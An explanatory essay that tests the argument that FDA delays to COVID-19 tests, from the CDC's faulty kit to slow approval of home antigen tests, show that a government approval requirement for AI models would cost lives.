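# COVID-19 test delays at the FDA as an argument against requiring government approval of AI models

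## The argument and the rules behind it

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the US agency that decides which drugs and medical devices may go on sale, and diagnostic tests count as devices. When COVID-19 appeared, the FDA took the position that anyone in the United States who made a test for the disease needed its permission before selling the test or using it on patients. Laboratory tests then reached the public late in the first weeks of the epidemic, as did cheap home tests after that. Opponents of requiring government approval for artificial intelligence models cite these delays as a warning.

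Their argument has four premises:

1. The FDA's permission rule delayed COVID-19 tests.
2. The delay cost many lives.
3. The cause was the way approval gates work (rules that forbid a product until a regulator says yes), and not bad luck.
4. An approval gate for AI models would work the same way.

If all four hold, a government that makes AI developers wait for approval should expect to cause harm, most of which will go unnoticed.

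The COVID part of the argument predates the AI part. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made it in 2021 in Astral Codex Ten's *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab*, an essay prompted by the FDA's approval of an Alzheimer's drug. He wrote that the countries that came through the pandemic best, such as South Korea and Taiwan, did so by testing people and tracing their contacts. American laboratories, he said, had excellent tests "that they were banned from using", and the delay killed thousands. The economist John Cochrane (2021) reprinted both claims on his blog. Alexander also generalized from this episode. He worried that readers would conclude only that COVID had caught the FDA unprepared, and Marginal Revolution's *The FDA Is Still Much Too Strict* (2021) quoted his reply: "Every single thing the FDA does is like this." He said the public never hears of the other cases because they concern rare diseases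 with a few hundred patients. His essay is a doctor's angry testimony, and supporting premise 3 would require something closer to a count of cases.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, is a good example of the AI half of the argument. It mentions COVID testing in one sentence, in a list with beta blockers (heart drugs that reached Americans years after Europeans), AIDS treatments and home genetic tests. It also adds a mechanism for premise 3. Officials are blamed when a product they approved hurts someone, but nobody blames them for the people who die while a useful product waits for approval, whom the essay calls the "invisible graveyard". Officials who respond to blame will therefore lean towards delay whatever the product, so the essay argues that an AI regulator would do the same.

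The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current. This comparison is loose, because the drug figure includes all the laboratory research and clinical trials as well as the FDA's review. Two more of the essay's objections, that paperwork favours big companies and that licensing software might violate free speech, don't depend on the COVID history.

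The argument became topical in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which developers would release new models once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) linked the plan to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos would expose business and government networks to attack. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and the order President Trump later signed made government vetting voluntary.

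The complaint against the agency also has a slogan, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's "FDA Delenda Est". By tradition, the Roman senator Cato the Elder ended his speeches, whatever their subject, by demanding the destruction of Rome's rival Carthage. Later writers shortened the demand to *Carthago delenda est*, "Carthage must be destroyed", and Mowshowitz replaced Carthage with the FDA. In a weekly column on the pandemic on 31 December 2020, he called the agency president of the "Delenda Est Club". He wrote as if readers already knew the joke, so he had probably been making it for some time. The exact phrase appears about a year later, during the Omicron wave, near the end of *Testing, Testing, Hopefully*, his post about the shortage of home tests. Much like Cato, he used it as a refrain in pieces about other subjects.

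Some readers disliked the violence of the phrase. Its defenders took it to mean radically reforming the FDA, or possibly abolishing it. Mowshowitz wrote it about the FDA, but he supports a well-built approval regime for the most capable AI models.

### What the FDA had to permit

Two kinds of diagnostic test matter here. A PCR test copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. It is the most common "molecular" test and usually needs a laboratory, and in 2020 results could take from a few hours to a week. An antigen test detects proteins of the virus. It is cheap and gives a result within an hour, but it misses more infections than PCR. A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people it correctly reports as positive. If 100 infected people take a test with a sensitivity of 80%, about 80 will test positive and the other 20 will wrongly test negative.

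In ordinary times, a company that wants to sell a new kind of test must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the test is safe and effective. Gathering that evidence takes too long during an epidemic. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress therefore created the emergency use authorization (EUA), which lets the FDA permit an unapproved product while an emergency lasts. The FDA had used it for avian flu in 2013 and Zika in 2016, but on a much smaller scale than for COVID-19.

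On 31 January 2020, the Secretary of Health and Human Services declared a public health emergency. On 4 February, he separately declared that circumstances justified emergency use authorizations (EUAs) for COVID-19 tests. Accounts of the period often treat the two declarations as one, but it was the second that allowed the FDA to issue EUAs for the tests.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) lists the four legal conditions for an EUA. The agent named in the declaration must cause a serious or life-threatening disease. The scientific evidence so far must give good grounds for thinking that the product "may be effective" against that disease or in diagnosing it. It must also be reasonable to believe that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. Finally, there must be no adequate,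 approved and available alternative.

"May be effective" is a far lower standard than "reasonable assurance", and the FDA lowered it further in the spring of 2020. Patient samples were scarce, so the agency let developers show that their tests worked on contrived samples, which are human specimens spiked with material such as inactivated virus. The FDA authorized 59 tests on such evidence.

However little evidence an EUA requires, the developer still has to wait for the FDA's decision. The developer may first ask the FDA whether its data will be sufficient. It then submits a formal request, with validation data that let reviewers judge how often the test gives false results. If the FDA authorizes the test, it attaches conditions. The developer must supply fact sheets for doctors and patients, report suspected false results, and ask the FDA again before changing the test or how it is used.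 The FDA can revoke the authorization if the test performs poorly.

### Laboratories that make their own tests

Many hospital and university laboratories design some of their own tests and run them on samples that doctors send in. A test that a single certified laboratory designs and uses itself, without selling it to others, is called a laboratory-developed test (LDT). If the laboratory shares the test with a second laboratory, it becomes a manufacturer of test kits, and nobody disputes that the FDA may regulate test kits. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) therefore needed an emergency use authorization (EUA) for its test, which it planned to ship around the country.

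A separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), covers the laboratories themselves. A different agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, runs it. According to *Deadly Delay* (Evans and Clayton, 2020), CLIA regulates the people and procedures that produce a test result. A laboratory needs a certificate that matches the difficulty of its work, and only those certified for high-complexity testing should develop LDTs. Such a laboratory must establish that a new test is accurate before it reports any results to patients. It must also periodically run the test on specimens whose correct results others have already determined. Inspectors review the records every two years, so they may not check a new test until months after it came into use.

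The system has known weaknesses. A 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found lax enforcement. CLIA also checks only whether a test detects what it is meant to detect, not whether the result is relevant to the patient's health. This is a serious gap for genetic tests, because a laboratory can accurately identify a gene variant whose effects are unknown. The health law scholars Evans and Clayton doubt that the gap matters much for infections, because finding the microbe gives a doctor most of the information they want.

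The emergency declaration loosened the rules for companies selling test kits, as Congress intended, but it added a step for hospital laboratories when their speed mattered most. Without a declaration, a company selling a PCR test would have to satisfy the FDA's ordinary standard. With one, it had to meet only the lower standard of "may be effective". A hospital laboratory with a high-complexity certificate would ordinarily check the same test itself, as CLIA requires, and start testing patients the same day, because by long custom the FDA did not review LDTs beforehand. In the emergency, the FDA treated a laboratory's own COVID-19 test as an unapproved product that needed an EUA.

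Evans and Clayton quote a laboratory director whose team wanted to build a coronavirus test in February 2020: "The Food and Drug Administration told us to stop."

Evans and Clayton argue that the FDA had no power to do this. The emergency law covers medical products, they say, and an LDT is part of a professional service. By their analogy, a doctor who makes reading glasses to write prescriptions with has not manufactured a medical device. They point out that the FDA did not claim authority over laboratory services in its 2017 guidance on emergency powers, and they trace the claim to a series of guidance documents that began on 29 February 2020. They concede that LDTs technically seem to fit the statute's definition of a device, so the FDA's position had some basis. The agency had tried to bring LDTs under its control in 2014 and dropped the attempt two years later, after objections that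 included doubts about its jurisdiction.

For the argument about AI, the legal question matters less than the practical one. Lawful or not, many laboratories treated the requirement as binding.

### Three kinds of rule

People who say "an FDA for AI" usually mean one kind of rule, but governments have other kinds, and they used more than one during COVID-19.

An *approval gate* forbids a product until a regulator approves it. A driving test works the same way. A learner may not drive alone until she passes, however well she drives, and if the examiners have a three-month backlog, she waits three months. Ordinary FDA approval and EUAs are both approval gates, and Hassett described one in his remark.

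Under a *notification rule*, the maker checks its own product, tells the regulator and proceeds, and the regulator reviews the matter afterwards. Tax returns work this way, since people calculate their own tax and file the form, and an auditor may check it later. The FDA switched to such a rule for qualified laboratories on 29 February 2020, in the same guidance that put its claim over LDTs in writing. A laboratory could begin testing once it had validated its test and notified the FDA by email, but it had to submit a full EUA request within 15 business days. On 16 March the FDA dropped the EUA request for tests that detect antibodies from a past infection. On 4 May it ended this exemption for commercial manufacturers and gave them 10 business days to apply. CLIA is similar to a notification rule in that the laboratory does its own checking and the inspector comes later. But under CLIA a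 laboratory needs a certificate before it can begin testing, and it doesn't have to give notice of each new test.

Under a *stop power*, a maker may release a product unless the regulator acts to block it. The maker doesn't have to apply or give notice, so the regulator alone is responsible for noticing any danger. The FDA's power to revoke an EUA resembles this, but it applies only to products the agency has already authorized.

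In practice, these rules differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing, whether from overwork, caution or slowness. Under an approval requirement, a product that nobody has rejected still stays off the market, and the people who need it go without. Under a stop power, the same inaction lets a dangerous product reach the market. A notification rule also lets the product through, but the regulator at least knows that it exists and has the maker's assurance that somebody checked it. That assurance is sometimes unreliable. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA's relaxed policies of 2020 let problematic tests onto the market.

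The blame mechanism behind premise 3 depends on this default. An official who must approve a product before its release can avoid blame by waiting, because the harm of waiting is hard to see. If she only has the power to stop a product, waiting doesn't protect her, since any harm that follows from her inaction will be linked to a specific product. Someone could therefore accept all four premises, reject an approval requirement for AI, and still want one of the other two rules. The order that Trump signed is weaker than all three rules. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, as Newsday (2026) reported, but a developer may decline to take part.

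## Did the permission rule cause the PCR shortage of early 2020?

The rule delayed laboratory tests, but it was only one of several causes of the shortage. The CDC made a faulty test, and the rule discouraged other laboratories from replacing it with their own. The rule's share of the blame depends on how many of those laboratories were ready to start testing.

### Twenty-five days with one authorized test

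The CDC normally makes the first American test for a new disease, because it is usually the first to get samples of the germ. The FDA expected the same in 2020, and thought the CDC's test would meet the country's needs until other developers had their own. The two agencies began discussing the new disease on 9 January. The CDC completed its submission on 3 February and the FDA authorized the test the next day, according to a 2022 review of the FDA's handling of COVID-19 tests by the HHS Office of Inspector General.

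The CDC made the test available to 115 laboratories, including state and local public health laboratories and military ones. A laboratory has to check that a new kit works before using it on patients, and many of these checks failed. By 10 February, 10 public health laboratories had reported trouble with a component called N3, and two days later 26 had. On 15 February the CDC said some laboratories were also having trouble with a second component, N1.

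The FDA was slow to see how bad this was. It dealt with test developers and rarely with the laboratories that used the tests, so it assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were testing patients. On 21 February the CDC told the FDA that only seven were using the test, but that these and the CDC's own laboratories in Atlanta were meeting the nation's needs. Three days later the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to let some laboratories use tests they had developed themselves.

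On 26 February the FDA let laboratories use the kit without its N3 component, and on 28 February the CDC began sending out corrected kits. On 29 February the FDA authorized a second test, from New York State's health department, and announced its notification rule for qualified laboratories. Until then, the CDC's test had been the only authorized one in the country for 25 days.

### What was wrong with the kit

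A PCR test uses primers, short pieces of DNA that mark out a stretch of the virus's genetic material for copying. It also uses a probe, which gives off light as the copies build up. The CDC's kit had three sets of primers and probes, called N1, N2 and N3, each aimed at a different part of one viral gene. N1 and N2 matched only the new virus. N3 also matched its close relatives, so that the test would still work if the new virus mutated. A sample counted as positive only if all three sets lit up. If only one or two did, the result was inconclusive and the laboratory had to repeat the test.

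In the faulty kits, N3 and sometimes N1 gave a positive signal when the laboratory tested plain water. To find out why, CDC scientists later compared the distributed kits with reagents the CDC had made earlier, and for N3 also with reagents from an outside company (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*).

N1 was contaminated. N1 from the distributed kits gave false signals in 2% of the water samples, while N1 from the earlier batch gave none. When the scientists sequenced the DNA behind the false signals, about a third of it matched a synthetic piece of the viral gene that the CDC had made around the same time. The synthetic piece differed from the real virus by four letters, so the matching DNA could not have come from a patient.

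N3 had a design flaw. One end of its probe could stick to one end of a primer, and the two then copied each other and gave off light with no virus present. This happened in all three versions, at a rate of 0.5% to 2% in the earlier batch and the outside company's reagents, but 97% in the distributed kits. Lee and colleagues could not explain the difference, but found that the fault grew worse as the reagents aged.

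In February 2020 an FDA official visited the CDC's laboratories and concluded that the test's design was sound and contamination was to blame. Contamination did explain the problem with N1, but N3 had a design flaw, which the FDA's review had missed when the agency authorized the kit. The review could hardly have caught the contamination, which happened after the CDC had made the batch it used for validation.

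According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the CDC assigned the kit to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and no written procedures for manufacturing tests. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The laboratory also needed synthetic viral material to check the kit, and outside suppliers couldn't start for at least two weeks, so it pressed another CDC laboratory to make the material at the same time as the kit's primers and probes. That second laboratory normally avoided making both at once because of the risk of contamination. The auditors could not rule out contamination there, but Lee and colleagues place it later, while the finished reagents were in a research laboratory for quality checks.

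The CDC, not the FDA, was responsible for the disorder in these quality control checks. The inspector general found about four versions of the procedures in use, and the instructions sent to the public health laboratories differed from those the CDC had given the FDA. The CDC also shipped the kits before it had finished checking them.

### The case for blaming the FDA

Evans and Clayton call the FDA's intervention "possibly the deadliest regulatory overreach in U.S. history", but they don't say its guidance was unlawful. Guidance only makes recommendations, and a laboratory could have ignored it without breaking the law. The problem, in their view, was that laboratories treated it as binding, because most have little expertise in regulation and no wish to fight a regulator in court. By July 2020, 37 clinical laboratories had applied for and received EUAs for their own tests. Evans and Clayton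 add that the FDA asked for much the same validation that CLIA already required, so scarce laboratory staff spent part of the emergency on unfamiliar paperwork.

They also treat the FDA's claim over these tests as new in 2020. But FDA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had expected laboratories to get EUAs for their own tests in six earlier emergencies, including H1N1 flu and Zika (*FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available*, 2022). This doesn't prove that the FDA had the power, but it makes the policy look more like an existing practice than a sudden attempt to gain authority.

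The rule also slowed the repair of the CDC's kit. Laboratories had to use the test exactly as the FDA had authorized it, so those whose N3 component failed could not leave it out, even if N1 and N2 worked. The CDC began considering contingency plans on 15 February. On 26 February the FDA agreed to let laboratories omit N3, after the CDC had sent data showing that results would not suffer. The CDC spent some of those 11 days producing the data, which a careful laboratory would have wanted even without the rule.

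The most famous case is the Seattle flu study, which was already collecting nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms. In late January its laboratory prepared to test the swabs for the coronavirus. According to Evans and Clayton, officials ordered the laboratory to stop on 16 February because it had no FDA approval.

The FDA was only part of the obstacle. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that the FDA could not approve the Seattle study's test because the study relied on a research laboratory that was not certified for clinical work. CLIA exempts research laboratories only if they don't report results for use in patients' care. Even without any FDA rule, the Seattle team would have needed a certificate before telling people they were infected. The notification rule of 29 February would not have helped them either, because it covered only laboratories certified for high-complexity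 work.

The researchers could have counted infections without telling people their results. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Work with the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics Helped Labs* notes that tests used only to track the spread of disease needed no EUA, and that academics and clinicians were confused about this. But the researchers would then have known that a particular swab was positive and said nothing to the person it came from. The case is good evidence that American rules as a whole were badly suited to an epidemic, but weaker evidence against the FDA's approval requirement in particular.

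### How many laboratories were ready?

Critics of the FDA can also point to the number of laboratories that gave notice after the notification rule took effect on 29 February. Seven had done so within the first week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May.

These figures support the critics less than they first seem to. If the laboratories had lacked only permission, they should have started within days. Seven did, but the other 238 took up to ten weeks, even though they didn't have to wait for approval. Most of those 238 must have lacked something else or not yet built a test.

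Many developers lacked material to validate their tests with. Of the 226 who told the inspector general that they had tried to get it, 173 had found doing so at least somewhat challenging. The survey covers only developers who chose to answer, so this proportion may not hold for all of them. Most developers had little access to samples until the middle or end of March. CLIA would have required them to validate their tests even if the FDA had not been involved. Still, the FDA decided how much evidence was enough, and it waited until 29 February to recommend fewer patient samples and more artificial ones.

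The FDA's best defence is its statement, in a footnote to GAO's report, that no developer except the CDC sent it a set of clinical validation data before the end of February. If so, no finished application was waiting for a reviewer while the epidemic spread. The FDA also took only three days on average to decide on a request in March 2020, though the average had risen to 65 days by December 2021, after thousands of requests had arrived.

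But a permission rule can cause delay even when the regulator has nothing to review, because it can put people off applying. In late February, the FDA learned from laboratories' letters that many did not know they could seek an EUA for their own tests. Others knew but gave up, and one developer told the inspector general that before 29 February "the obstacles were so high that we could not apply for an EUA". The original form for molecular tests was 30 pages long, though the FDA later cut it to nine, and until some point in February the agency wanted every request on paper. A hospital laboratory that expected these obstacles had little reason to start work on a test.

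For that reason, the seven laboratories that came forward in the first week are a low estimate of those the rule held back. But the requirement applied to qualified laboratories only from 4 February to 29 February, so it cannot have directly delayed any of them by more than 25 days. Those days were important because the virus was spreading and almost nobody was looking for it. The great increase in supply, however, came from contractors making the CDC's test, who released over a million tests in the first week of March and over 10 million in the third.

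The government also had no plan in case the CDC's test failed. No single federal body was in charge of emergency testing. The FDA had reviewers on standby and the CDC was trying to repair its kit, but neither was responsible for arranging a second supplier in advance. The rule made the lack of a backup worse because it left the whole country dependent on one manufacturer's quality control.

### South Korea and Europe

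South Korea, which Scott Alexander cited as a country that tested properly, also required government approval for tests. It had created its own emergency authorization for them after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease. On 27 January 2020, Korean health officials called in about 20 companies, told them the country needed a test and promised quick approval. They authorized the first company's kit on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorized the CDC's, and a second on 12 February. By the end of the month, four companies had authorized kits.

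The American and South Korean governments both required permission, and both could grant it quickly. South Korea sought out manufacturers before it had many cases, and it didn't rely on a single test. Its experience suggests that approval requirements don't have to produce delays like the American one. The FDA's rule may still have contributed to the shortage, because it also covered hospital laboratories that would otherwise have been free to begin testing.

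European laboratories had the same kind of accident. *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* (Mögling, Meijer and colleagues, 2020) presents detailed reports from ten laboratories in eight countries whose primers and probes arrived contaminated with synthetic viral material. Six commercial suppliers had delivered contaminated batches, probably because so many customers had ordered the same sequences at once. Three of the ten were central laboratories responsible for expanding testing across their countries, and the contamination delayed that work by 7 to 14 days.

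Contamination did less damage in Europe because laboratories there had more alternatives. By 29 January, 38 laboratories in 24 countries could already test for the virus. Some had clean reagents from earlier orders, and others got help from a neighbour. European Union law at the time also exempted tests that a health institution made for its own use from the rules for commercial kits. Europe differed from the United States in other ways, including a published German protocol that everyone could copy from mid-January, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the American rule. It does suggest that contamination alone need not have delayed testing for most of February.

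### What happened when the FDA stopped checking first

The approval requirement had also been keeping out flawed tests, as the relaxed rules of 2020 showed. Of the first seven laboratories to use the notification rule, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with their test's design or validation. The FDA later examined 125 EUA requests from laboratories and found design or validation problems in 82. Not all of those tests were giving patients wrong results, since a sound test can be poorly validated, and the inspector general judged the effect on public health unclear. The FDA worked with the laboratories to fix the problems and eventually refused several of the tests.

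Antibody tests went much worse. On 16 March the FDA stopped asking for EUA requests for them. It considered them mainly a research tool, since they cannot diagnose a current infection, and it wanted its reviewers to focus on diagnostic tests. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market under this policy. Some performed badly, and others came with false claims that they could diagnose COVID-19 or that the FDA had approved them.

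Even a fairly accurate antibody test can mislead when few people have had the disease. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have been infected, and a test finds all 50 but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag about 48 people who never had the virus, so nearly half of its positive results will be wrong. Anyone who took a positive result as proof of immunity might have stopped taking precautions.

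When the FDA ended this exemption for commercial manufacturers on 4 May, only 12 antibody tests had gone through its review. Manufacturers that did not apply had to stop distributing their tests. The National Cancer Institute evaluated many of the products in its own laboratories, and by early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the requests to authorize those tests lacked adequate performance data. By July 2021 the FDA had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from the list of tests it tolerated. FDA officials have since called the March policy flawed.

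GAO documented a problem with the diagnostic tests that developed more slowly. A notification rule relies on the agency reviewing the notifications, and by the end of September 2021 the FDA had received more than 3,000 EUA requests. It had authorized 412 tests and was allowing another 370 that it had not reviewed, without knowing how many of the 370 were in use. One commercial antibody test had stayed on the list for 359 days before the FDA declined to authorize it. FDA officials told GAO that by the autumn of 2020 they thought the risks of unreviewed tests were beginning to outweigh the benefits, but the agency did not start to phase them out until November 2021.

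Associations representing test developers told GAO that the FDA's relaxed policy had been instrumental in expanding testing early on, and one wished the FDA had adopted it sooner. GAO did not conclude that the FDA should have not relaxed its policy, but it criticized the agency for having no policy on when to begin or end such leniency. It recommended that the FDA write one, and the health department agreed.

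### The courts and laboratory tests

The government changed its policy twice during the pandemic on whether laboratories needed permission to use tests they had developed themselves. In August 2020 the health department announced that the FDA would no longer require emergency use authorizations (EUAs) for these tests unless it first made a formal rule, with public comment. In November 2021 the department withdrew that policy, and the FDA again expected laboratories to get an EUA before using their tests.

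In May 2024 the FDA issued a formal rule to phase in regulation of most LDTs as medical devices over four years. Laboratory associations sued. On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down, holding that these tests are professional services and that Congress had left their regulation to CLIA. Evans and Clayton had drawn essentially the same distinction five years earlier. The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally withdrew the rule that September.

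The judgment concerned the FDA's ordinary powers. But the emergency law covers only drugs, devices and biological products, so the FDA would now find it hard to require an EUA for a hospital laboratory's own test in another epidemic. The judgment does not affect the FDA's power over test kits.

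## What the slow approval of home tests cost

Home tests are kits, so nobody disputed that the FDA could require permission for them. Americans waited much longer for these tests than the 25 days that hospital laboratories were delayed in February 2020. Drugstores began selling cheap home tests without a prescription only in the spring of 2021, a year after one scientist asked the FDA to permit hers. The 117,000 lost lives that critics cite are those that tests of this kind could have saved.

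### From the clinic to the drugstore

At the end of July 2020, the FDA published a template telling developers what a home test had to achieve. A test sold without a prescription had to detect at least 90% of the infections that PCR detected. *Improving the FDA* (Rinehart, 2023) reports that it also had to give a negative result for more than 99% of uninfected people. Developers had to show, with 100 volunteers, that ordinary people could use the kit. ProPublica's *This Scientist Created a Rapid Test Just Weeks Into the Pandemic* describes a call in which an FDA official said that nobody had applied by mid-September.

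On 26 August 2020 the FDA authorized Abbott's antigen test, BinaxNOW, for clinics. A health worker swabs the patient's nose, twirls the swab on a card and, 15 minutes later, reads the lines without a machine. The FDA compared the design to a pregnancy test. But it limited the test to patients whom a health worker suspected of having COVID-19, within seven days of their first symptoms.

In November the FDA authorized the first test that people could use entirely at home, but it required a prescription. On 15 December the agency authorized the first one without a prescription, an antigen test from Ellume that sends its result to a phone. The FDA reported that Ellume expected to make just over three million of them in January. On 16 December the agency let people use BinaxNOW at home, but only if they had a prescription and recent symptoms, and a telehealth worker had to guide them through the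 test. Abbott set the price at $25, including the video supervision (Abbott 2020).

On 5 March 2021 the FDA authorized Cue's home test, a molecular rather than an antigen test, for use without a prescription. According to the FDA, it has a single-use cartridge and a battery-powered reader that comes separately.

On 31 March 2021, the FDA dropped the prescription requirement for BinaxNOW and a similar test, QuickVue. In *US allows 2 more over-the-counter COVID-19 home tests*, Perrone (2021) reported that the earlier conditions had limited the use of both. They were to sell in packs of two for $15 to $20. The FDA authorized Flowflex, another cheap antigen test, in October 2021.

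BinaxNOW took seven months to get from clinics to drugstores. It is hard to tell how much of that time the FDA spent reviewing it because, as Rinehart complains, the agency does not routinely publish when it receives applications. Abbott may have spent some of those months gathering evidence that people could use the test at home.

### Irene Bosch's test

Irene Bosch applied to the FDA on 21 March 2020. Her small company, E25Bio, had adapted a method for detecting tropical diseases to produce a test strip that showed a red line within 15 minutes. She told ProPublica that a factory could soon make at least 100,000 strips a week for less than $10 each. Her application relied on laboratory samples, which had been enough in her earlier work, but an FDA reviewer told her that she needed a clinical trial.

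By April Bosch had arranged a trial with three Florida hospitals. Her test found 80% of the infections that PCR found and correctly cleared 94% of the uninfected. The FDA wanted fewer false positives. The July template then set a 90% bar for sensitivity, which Bosch knew she couldn't meet. In a later trial, 257 people who used a shared laboratory building took her test at home and a PCR test twice a week, and her test's sensitivity was 79%. In late October the FDA gave her 48 hours to answer a request for more data. She missed the deadline, and the agency closed her application. Soon afterwards the company's leaders asked her to resign.

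In November 2021 the FDA lowered the bar for single-use home tests to 80%. ProPublica wrote that Bosch's tests from a year and a half earlier had "missed that bar by 1%", and Zvi Mowshowitz repeated the line in his December 2021 post on the shortage.

The line leaves out the false positives. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have the virus. If Bosch's test were as accurate as it was in Florida, it would find 80 of them and wrongly flag 594 of the other 9,900, so about seven in eight positive results would be wrong. A test with 99% specificity would wrongly flag 99. People can confirm a positive result with PCR, but in the spring of 2020 those results often took days. The FDA's objection was reasonable for a test that healthy people would take routinely. It was weaker for people with symptoms, or in places where the virus was common.

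The FDA would not discuss Bosch's case, but said that many home-test applications contained incomplete or poor data and that it would quickly have authorized a well-supported test in early or mid-2020. Bosch replied on Democracy Now! that she wanted the FDA to protect the public, but that in 2020 it had given no clear directions for using antigen tests. The dates support her claim about directions, since the template appeared four months after she applied. Three experts who reviewed her submissions for ProPublica thought the test was close to what the FDA later accepted.

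### One test or many

The 90% bar came from the FDA's practice of judging a test by the share of PCR-positive people it would catch in a single use. The epidemiologist Michael Mina and his colleagues argued in November 2020 that this was the wrong measure for a cheap test. Rinehart quotes their alternative, "the sensitivity of the testing regimen", which means the share of infections that a population finds by testing repeatedly.

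PCR can detect remnants of the virus for days after a person has stopped being infectious. Rapid antigen tests miss many of these people, which lowers the tests' measured accuracy against PCR but does little harm if the aim is to stop transmission. David Paltiel, a public health professor at Yale, told ProPublica that PCR tests detect infection and rapid tests detect infectiousness, yet both had to follow rules designed for diagnosis.

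Testing again also catches some of the infections that the first test misses. A test with 79% sensitivity misses 21 of every 100 infected people. A second test would miss 21% of those 21, or about 4 people, if its errors were independent of the first test's. They are not independent, because antigen tests miss people who have little virus, and someone who tests negative in the morning for that reason will probably test negative again in the evening.

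Testing again after two or three days helps catch some of these people. Those in the first days of an infection will have far more virus by then, so the second test will probably detect it. People at the end of an infection will have even less virus and will be missed again, but they are unlikely to infect anyone. Two tests a few days apart would therefore miss more than 4 in 100 by the FDA's measure, but a smaller share by Mina's.

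Larremore et al. (2021) modelled how virus levels rise and fall during an infection. They compared a test that detects 1,000 copies of the virus per millilitre with one that needs 100,000, and calculated how much infectiousness each would remove at different testing frequencies. They assumed that people become infectious only above a million copies, so even the weaker test could detect anyone who was infectious that day. If the assumption is right, the weaker test, used often, would remove most of the infectiousness that the stronger one would.

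The FDA did not accept this reasoning in 2020. It would not consider accuracy figures broken down by the amount of virus, because it thought the usual way of measuring the amount was inconsistent. At first, it also did not authorize tests on the condition that companies sell them in packs for repeated use. In March 2021 it published a template for such packs, and the authorizations of 31 March covered repeated screening of people without symptoms, according to the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2021). The agency had adopted much of Mina's approach while keeping its approval requirement.

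The FDA had reason to be cautious about home tests. Someone who takes a single test before visiting an elderly parent may treat a negative result as proof that the visit is safe. The FDA warned of false results when it announced the Ellume and BinaxNOW home tests. Scientific American's *Rapid COVID Tests Are Coming to Stores Near You* reported that false negatives were a particular problem in people without symptoms, the group that mass screening is meant to reach. In August 2020, the epidemiologist Jennifer Nuzzo worried that people would make important decisions based on results that were hard to interpret.

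In October 2021 Ellume began recalling batches of its home test, which the FDA had authorized, because a manufacturing fault caused too many false positives. As with the CDC's kit, reviewing the design beforehand could not prevent a fault in later production.

### Where the 117,000 deaths come from

Rinehart writes that rapid tests would have averted over 117,000 deaths and raised US output by $395 billion if they had been available from 1 June 2020 to the end of the year. He attributes these losses to the FDA. The figures come from *Economic Benefits of COVID-19 Screening Tests* (Atkeson, Droste and colleagues, 2020), which Mina co-wrote. The paper models how a national program of mass testing would affect the spread of the virus and the economy. In the model, people go out and spend less when deaths rise.

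Clement (2021), in *Saving lives and spurring growth*, sets out three versions of the program, each testing people weekly for seven months:

| Program | Check on a positive result | Extra testing cost | Extra output | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | PCR for half of positives | $50 billion | $244 billion | 65,000 |
| B | PCR for all positives | $55 billion | $541 billion | 152,000 |
| C | A second rapid test | $28 billion | $395 billion | 117,000 |

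Rinehart's figures come from Program C. All three programs assume that cheap tests exist and are legal, so the differences between them show how much depends on the program's design.

Program C's first requirement is enough tests for about 330 million people every week, which is about 47 million tests a day, or roughly 10 billion over the seven months. When the FDA authorized BinaxNOW for clinics, Abbott planned to make up to 50 million a month, and a month's output would have lasted the program about a day. Bosch's 100,000 tests a week would have been enough to test one American in 3,300.

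The tests also have to be cheap, and somebody has to pay for them. The program in Gill (2020), *Comprehensive COVID-19 Screening Would Pay for Itself Many Times Over*, pairs a $2 test with a $5 one at federal expense, on a scale far beyond anything the government had tried. People who bought drugstore packs in 2021 paid $7.50 to $10 a test themselves.

Home tests also help only if people take them. The model tests randomly selected people at the chosen rate, so it doesn't predict how many would refuse. When New Hampshire offered a million free tests in late November 2021, residents claimed about 800,000 within a day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. That is some evidence of demand, but ordering a free box during a frightening winter is easier than testing every week for seven months.

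Finally, Program C assumes that half of those who test positive isolate. Gill cites a large British study in which fewer than 18% of people with symptoms did so. Many American hourly workers would have lost pay by staying home. Low compliance would reduce the benefit but not eliminate it. *Clinical and Economic Impact of Widespread Rapid Testing to Decrease SARS-CoV-2 Transmission* presents a separate model in which mass testing still prevents more than 900,000 infections in 60 days when only a quarter of people take part and only a quarter of those who test positive isolate.

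FDA approval alone would not have produced such a program. The government also had to order billions of tests, and in 2020 the officials in charge didn't want to. Brett Giroir of the health department told reporters that July: "You do not beat the virus by shotgun testing everybody, all the time." A $666 million National Institutes of Health program to speed up new tests spent most of its money that year on PCR.

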